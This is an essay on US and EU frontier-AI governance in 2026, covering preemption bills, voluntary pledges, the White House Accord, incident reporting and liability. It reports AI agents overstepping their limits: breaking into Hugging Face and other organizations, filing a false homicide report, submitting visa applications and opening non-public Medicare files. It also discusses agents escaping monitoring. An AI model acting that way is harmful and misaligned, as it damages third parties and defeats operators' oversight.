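Only Congress can settle the matter for the whole country. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers.

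The draft offered each side something but was unpopular. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned on June 16 that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

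Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. But those three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill would still constrain the states that have acted.

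On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", in which a federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any more protective rules. Obernolte hasn't signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By early December, none of the attempts in Congress had overridden any state law.

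A federal floor would be hard to apply to state laws that are stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose Congress required two audits a year but gave developers five days to report an incident. The Illinois law, which requires one audit a year and a report within 72 hours, would have the weaker audit rule and the stricter deadline. If judges compared the laws one duty at a time, the 72-hour deadline would survive and the federal rule would replace the yearly audit. If they compared whole laws, the result would be uncertain. A floor could also leave companies facing different rules in different states, which is what they want preemption to end.

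At a debate on December 1, Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts deal with any remaining direct conflicts. Schruers said that companies want a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." A strong federal law could satisfy both of them until a state decided to go further.

Congress could also remove much of the repeated paperwork in Illinois without overriding the state's law. SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's if Illinois officials have designated it as equivalent. The federal standard must require incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it also violates Illinois law. The voluntary testing framework of June 2026 wouldn't qualify, because the order behind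 it doesn't require audits.

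## Obtaining voluntary pledges and checking that they are kept

With no federal law to enforce, two administrations have asked frontier developers for voluntary pledges. Joe Biden obtained a set in July 2023 and Donald Trump another in September 2026. A pledge can be ready within weeks and needs no vote in Congress, but it does the public little good unless outsiders can check whether the company has kept it.

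A checkable pledge has four parts: an act that the company will clearly either do or not do, a date, someone outside the company who can check, and a consequence for failing. A promise to "invest in security" has none of them. A company could instead promise to hire an outside firm by March 1 to try to steal its model's weights, to publish the result, and to delay its next release if the firm succeeds. This promise has all four parts, so the public would know if the company broke it.

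### The commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models' weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

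A few of these promises were specific, such as offering rewards for bug reports. Others, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", were so broad that it's hard to imagine a company breaking them. None had a deadline, an outside verifier or a penalty.

It was also unclear which models the commitments covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never build a model that was covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

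The White House hadn't arranged for anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and applied each one to all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every company on documents it had published by December 31, 2024, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. The whole team discussed any disagreements.

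The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored well where publishing information also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The 92 percent average for labeling AI-generated media is misleadingly high because companies that made no such media got the points automatically.

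Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but its individual scores fit only the lower figure. Of the five companies that scored above zero, three met two of the three indicators and the other two must have met one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

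These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, even though it may have good security reasons for not disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

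The study also doesn't establish whether the pledge changed anyone's behavior, since OpenAI and Anthropic might have published much the same material without it. It does clearly show that the promises were vague. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, and the ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons.

Since 2024, Trump has revoked Biden's executive order, but nobody has canceled the companies' commitments. California's SB 53 has turned part of the promise to report publicly into a legal duty. The Commerce Department has signed more testing agreements, so more companies might now earn the point for sharing information with the government.

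### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei asked for new promises and for laws to back them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Since then, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale.

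He wasn't asking companies to stop training models. He thought that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
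- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. The second step is hard to achieve through pledges alone, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes his proposal as including an antitrust waiver.

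Anthropic's pledge does fairly well on the four-part test. It specifies a definite act that starts immediately, and the evaluators can see far more than Wang and colleagues could. For example, they could check whether a security program exists even if the company has published nothing about it. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had begun working with the company.

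The pledge is weaker on consequences. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic invited its evaluators, so without a law it could presumably end the arrangement.

The New Indian Express column argues that the pace itself would be hard to check. Amodei models a speed limit on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. This is a strong objection to any agreement that relies on remote monitoring. Evaluators inside the company could at least see what the computers are doing, though they would still need an agreed way to measure how fast AI is improving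 itself.

### Support from rivals and a rebuff from Trump

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but didn't commit to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

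Altman's support also had limits. At a conference on September 15, he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace the technology safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's request to Congress the same month for mandatory national requirements. Perhaps Altman wants the government to set safety rules but let companies decide how fast to move.

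Some critics who share Amodei's worries don't want companies to decide how fast AI develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by Anthropic could help it stay ahead. This is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't make a slower pace a bad idea.

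Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. On September 14 he posted that his presidency was the only guardrail AI needed and that slowing down would help adversaries such as China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is George Stigler's theory that companies ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. But the theory fits poorly with Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in before any rival had to do the same.

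Trump's officials kept talking to Anthropic after his post. The Straits Times reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke with Anthropic's Tom Brown about AI safety the next day. The Pentagon said its position on the company hadn't changed.

### What the Accord contains

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

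1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
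4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Some reports describe the signatories as chief executives, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company. The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The White House later listed SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

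Several of these companies had already made promises to the White House. The table compares their scores in Wang and colleagues' study with their decisions in 2026.

| Company | Joined the 2023 commitments | Score | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | No |
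| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | Yes |
| xAI | Never | None | Yes |

The Accord therefore added xAI, a frontier developer that had stayed out of the earlier commitments, but left out two large companies that had signed in 2023 and scored above average.

The promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because it is clear whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. But the text sets no deadlines and names no auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

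The Accord also does much less than Amodei had asked for. It doesn't limit the pace of development, and an outside auditor without an employee's access could satisfy it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more generous in November, writing that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry".

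### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On October 4 he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton and also led by Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Michael. The task force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump told it to keep America ahead in AI, so its leaders have to promote the industry as well as oversee it.

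The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, as Stan reported. That started the 120-day period for its report, which is due around February 12, 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents.

The Force also commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The advisers are presumably the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which David Sacks co-chairs. If so, Sacks, one of the administration's strongest opponents of new rules, will help describe the dangers that might justify them. Participants didn't discuss new laws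 or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

On December 3, members of the Force and representatives of the six companies added the dates that the Accord lacked. The table lists the terms, as reported by CNA (2026), and what each does not settle.

| Deadline | Step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can stop a release |
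| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies and what the auditor may see |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | When all the controls will be working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six companies meet the same standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet, since the companies will only "aim" to do this |

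These dates are an improvement. In January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The last deadline falls 12 days before the Force's 120-day period ends, so the Force's report could state which companies had kept their promises.

But a company could meet all five deadlines without making its models safer. The steps put people and procedures in place to find problems, but they don't specify how safe a model must be or when a company should hold one back. Hiring a good auditor is still useful, because someone has to find a problem before the company can fix it.

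### Whether a quick pledge is better than no law

The best argument for the Accord is speed. Trump and the companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay. The companies are due to have auditors by the end of 2026, while the audits Illinois requires don't start until 2028. If AI is advancing as fast as Amodei believes, a year's head start could matter a lot. He wrote in September that passing laws takes time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

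A pledge also lets companies try different methods before lawmakers choose one. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to the controls, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Once six companies have working audits, any of them will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impossible.

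Amodei also thinks that reputation can partly substitute for penalties. When new employees chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread good practices, because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but it works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about. In Wang and colleagues' study, companies disclosed much more about their models' abilities than about how they protected the weights.

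Critics object that companies choose their own auditors. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for an auditor with modest standards. Under the Accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires publication, so customers and the public may never read the audits that are supposed to give them confidence.

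The other objection is that the Accord sets no consequences for a breach. Companies may still fear the government's displeasure. The Force has warned them that "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have both shown how much they can hurt a developer. A company that makes false public claims about an audit could also face action from the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the Force. But a company can't know what the consequences of breaking the Accord will be, because officials could overlook a serious failure by a friendly company and punish a critic for a small one.

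A weak pledge also risks delaying a stronger law. Officials can point to the Accord as proof that the problem is under control, and companies can ask for time to let it work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the "self-policing" of September with the government scrutiny in the June order. Anthropic had proposed binding audits that same month, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It still signed the Accord and kept asking for legislation, which shows that a company can treat the pledge as a first step.

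The companies could fix some of these weaknesses without a new law by publishing the auditors' names, terms and main findings, and by letting the working group choose the auditors, or at least approve them. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did and what they changed because of it. For the Accord, that report would be due on March 29, 2027.

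Penalizing developers that break their pledges is harder. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model from his time at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers have a private regulator, FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. It has that power because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join and the SEC supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI organization could expel a developer that broke the rules, but the developer could keep selling its models.

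## Applying existing law after an incident

After a model harms someone, officials can use laws that Congress and the states wrote before AI agents existed. According to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026), Emil Michael of the Pentagon considers existing laws more than sufficient for AI developers, based on his own reading and what FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had told him. The incidents of 2026 are a hard test of that view, because nobody has shown that the companies intended any of them.

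### What happened, and who was told

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a campaign that lasted four and a half days, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). OpenAI had given them goals, tools and permission to act without a person directing each step. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realize it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had breached several other services. The data they were known to have taken was fairly harmless.

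On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, starting in April. Developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

Anthropic later disclosed two incidents that didn't involve a break-in. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that one of the company's models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. In the other incident, a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that Anthropic notified the department, which processed none of the applications, and that the department's systems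 weren't compromised.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme, in June.

| Incident | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own role | Nearly a week before OpenAI realized |
| Three organizations, from April | Anthropic told the public on July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
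| False homicide report | Anthropic told the police | More than two months |
| Visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic told the State Department by mid-October | Under six months for the first |
| Medicare files, June | OpenAI told the government on September 10 | 84 days if the event was on June 18 |

### What each law requires

Four bodies of American law might apply to a developer in these cases.

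| Law | Who can bring a case | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The FTC | Either a misleading claim that matters to reasonable consumers, or a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wider benefits don't outweigh |
| Computer crime | The Justice Department, and some victims | For the main offenses, that someone intentionally got into a computer without authorization |
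| Product liability | Mostly injured people, under state law | A defect in a product that caused injury or property damage |
| Securities disclosure | The SEC, and investors | Usually, a materially misleading statement to investors, made knowingly or recklessly |

Consumer-protection law is the easiest of these to use after an accident, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. But it needs a claim to test if it wants to prove deception. Detailed public safety promises give the commission more to check, so safety-focused developers are more exposed to deception cases. The commission can bring an unfairness case without any promise, but it would struggle to show a substantial injury from visa forms that nobody processed. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

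Computer-crime law appears to cover the break-ins, but prosecutors would have to show what people at the company knew or intended. They could try to prove willful blindness, which the Supreme Court has described as believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Carelessness isn't enough. Prosecutors probably couldn't meet that standard the first time a developer's agent escaped. They would have a much better case if the company had seen several escapes and then switched off its monitoring.

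Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has cited product-liability law as part of the framework for holding developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He has also mentioned the SEC. Product-liability law gives federal agencies little to enforce, though, because victims bring most of the cases. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and financial loss alone usually doesn't support a claim. Legal experts have warned that product-liability and anti-hacking laws weren't written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

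SEC rules require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule is about the company's own systems and data, so it doesn't clearly cover an AI agent that damages someone else's. Anthropic has been listed only since November.

Porcaro thinks courts should treat advanced AI as they treat blasting with dynamite, which can hurt bystanders however careful the workers are. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and a jury would have to decide what counts as careful testing of a frontier model. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents caused the harm.

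The usual objection is that such a rule would make useful products too expensive to offer. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, said that making developers responsible for every harmful software error "will kill off software development", according to Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026). He would instead protect companies that had taken certain basic precautions and hold the rest liable. Porcaro's rule is narrower than the one Knake rejects because it covers only advanced AI, but it could still apply to many ordinary products unless courts limited it to agents that can act on other people's systems.

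Some critics of the industry agree with Michael that existing law is strong. Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies are announcing plans for illegally dangerous products while asking for their own regulator, preemption of state law and immunity from laws against collusion. Developers' public warnings could hurt them in court, because a company that has predicted a kind of accident can't easily claim it was unforeseeable.

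### The FTC and the Justice Department

On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand documents in an investigation without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the commission as preparing for legal action over product safety.

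The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, under a memorandum dated October 13. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it coordinates the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, recommends priorities and writes guidance for prosecutors. It has also absorbed the task force set up in January to challenge state AI laws.

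The memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters, which is a different problem from a developer losing control of its own agent. At the task force's request, prosecutors must notify it when they seek to open an AI case, and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. Even so, Bracewell expects the notices to slow investigations and give defense lawyers another office to lobby.

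The department addressed accidents more directly in guidance it issued on December 3. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations and disclaims any role for the department as a "general regulator" of AI. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will consider whether the company took part willfully or was willfully blind, what its AI was authorized to do, and how managers learned of problems. Telling a model to "follow the law" won't be enough to prove that a compliance program works.

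The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) quotes Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, urging companies to limit what agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing". Ignoring this advice isn't illegal, but a developer that does so may find it harder to persuade prosecutors that an incident was accidental.

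Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, had sounded stricter in October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes him as saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His remark is compatible with the December guidance if he meant that developers must repair the damage, but the Justice Department disagrees with him if he meant that they have committed a crime whenever an agent misbehaves.

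### The list that Michael promised

On November 4, Michael said that the Force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He argued that the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. By early December, there was no sign that officials had published the list.

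The December 3 guidance explains how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance program but doesn't go through the statutes one by one. A list of the statutes would still be useful, even if it contained nothing new. Officials who had to write down which law covers an agent that files false visa applications might find that none clearly does, which would weaken Michael's case against new legislation.

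### A warning in October and relief in November

After the visa and police incidents, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan reported. They told Axios that reporting incidents was a national-security duty rather than a voluntary step. But according to UA.News, the report didn't specify how they would monitor compliance or what the penalties would be. The Force has no statutory authority, so a company that reported late would have defied powerful officials but not necessarily broken a law. Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests he knew the October warning hadn't made reporting mandatory. However, Infobae reported that Michael has said the government can use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate.

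NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force also agreed at its first official meeting to set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. By November 12 its emphasis had shifted, and officials had asked agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

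Other accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, says the relief was for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes a passage about organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That description fits a bank whose defenses were overwhelmed by an AI attack much better than it fits the developer of the attacking agent. So the relief was probably meant mainly for victims, and the October warning to developers still stands.

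Either way, it is only a recommendation, and federal agencies can't use it to block private lawsuits or cases brought by states. CNA reported that another protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan* explains that the act gives companies legal protection when they share information about digital threats.

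### The Medicare files

If OpenAI's agent opened the Australian files on June 18, the company's notice of September 10 came 84 days later. Even if the agent opened them on June 30, the gap was 72 days.

Australian privacy law generally gives an organization 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. If serious harm is likely, it must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected. But this duty falls on whoever holds the records, in this case the government. An agency can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and the company whose AI agent caused the breach may have had no duty to report it unless it kept copies of the records. US data breach laws leave much the same gap because they also rely on the breached organization to report.

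Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 already protects some voluntary reporting. When an organization voluntarily tells the national cyber coordinator about an incident, officials generally can't use that information to bring a civil or regulatory case against it. They can still get the same facts from other sources, and the protection doesn't cover crimes. This is clearer than the American recommendation because Parliament set the limits in advance. But the act is mainly for organizations that suffer an incident, so it's doubtful whether OpenAI could have relied on it.

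To judge OpenAI's conduct fairly, Australian officials need to know when the company discovered the event. If it discovered the event in early September, its monitoring was poor but it gave notice quickly. If it knew in June, it waited almost three months to give notice.

### Punishment and protected reporting

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Let *R* be what it loses by reporting, *C* what it loses if it stays silent and someone finds out, and *q* the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about money reports when

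*R* < *q* × *C*.

In a hypothetical case where reporting costs a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the company stays silent unless getting caught would cost more than $50 million. Officials can lower the cost of reporting by limiting liability, raise the cost of getting caught by punishing late notice, or raise the chance of discovery by sending in outside auditors. The October warning was meant to raise the cost of getting caught, but companies can't tell by how much because officials named no penalty.

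If lowering *R* leads a developer to expect no punishment for an accident, the developer has less reason to prevent one. Knake would protect only companies that took basic precautions, while the Justice Department gives credit for both precautions and prompt self-reporting. The department's approach is sensible, but the credit is discretionary, so a company must report itself before it knows how much credit it will receive.

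American aviation handles the problem by treating near misses and accidents differently. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. It makes exceptions for crimes, accidents and pilots with a recent violation. Aircraft operators must immediately report any accident to a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board.

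Officials already have some of the vocabulary for a similar system. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The government could protect prompt reports of near misses and require reports of anything that reaches an outsider, while preserving victims' right to compensation. The definition of a control incident leaves out agents that a hacker has tricked into misbehaving, so a reporting rule would need to cover those separately.

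The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had filed a report. The FAA's waiver is also valuable to pilots because the agency can otherwise suspend their licenses. AI developers don't have a license to lose, so they would gain less from a waiver.

Pilots also trust NASA partly because it doesn't punish them. Michael, who is building the reporting system for AI companies, works for the Pentagon, which is still defending its designation of Anthropic in court. Anthropic might reasonably worry about what else the Pentagon would do with its reports. A civilian testing body would be a more natural recipient if it had enough staff. In a report covered by Cyprus Mail, the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, warns that a duty to report has limited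 value if the team receiving the reports can't act on them.

A reporting deadline also has to start at the right time. Cyprus requires an early warning of cyber incidents within six hours, but if that deadline had started when OpenAI learned of its role, it would have expired almost a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer could even gain time by monitoring its agents less closely, so a reporting rule would need to require monitoring as well.

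## Passing a binding law

Some gaps in existing law, such as the lack of a general duty on developers to report accidents, need new legislation. The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of a law that binds frontier developers, and it took years to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those later. The act became law in August 2024, and the duties for new general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

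### Which models the EU covers

The act has a basic set of duties for every general-purpose model and a stricter set for models with "systemic risk". The Commission presumes that a model belongs to the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the number in advance with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon unveiled on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them at a time, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). Only the active parameters count in the formula, so Ergo would cross the EU threshold if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens. Some developers have reported training models on more than that.

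A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is unusually harmless for its size. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the stricter group, for example because it has very many users. This power matters because developers can now get much of a large model's ability with far less computation by training a small model on its outputs.

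The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, so a developer can have duties in Brussels for a model that California ignores.

### What the developer has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

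For these models the developer has to run evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and then reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. These duties still apply if the developer releases the weights openly. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only until a model poses systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The EU has therefore already adopted something close to the rule Dario Amodei wants in the United States, which would make tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models.

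The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a model's release date can matter as much as its abilities.

### The code of practice

The act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail on how. More guidance is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the law.

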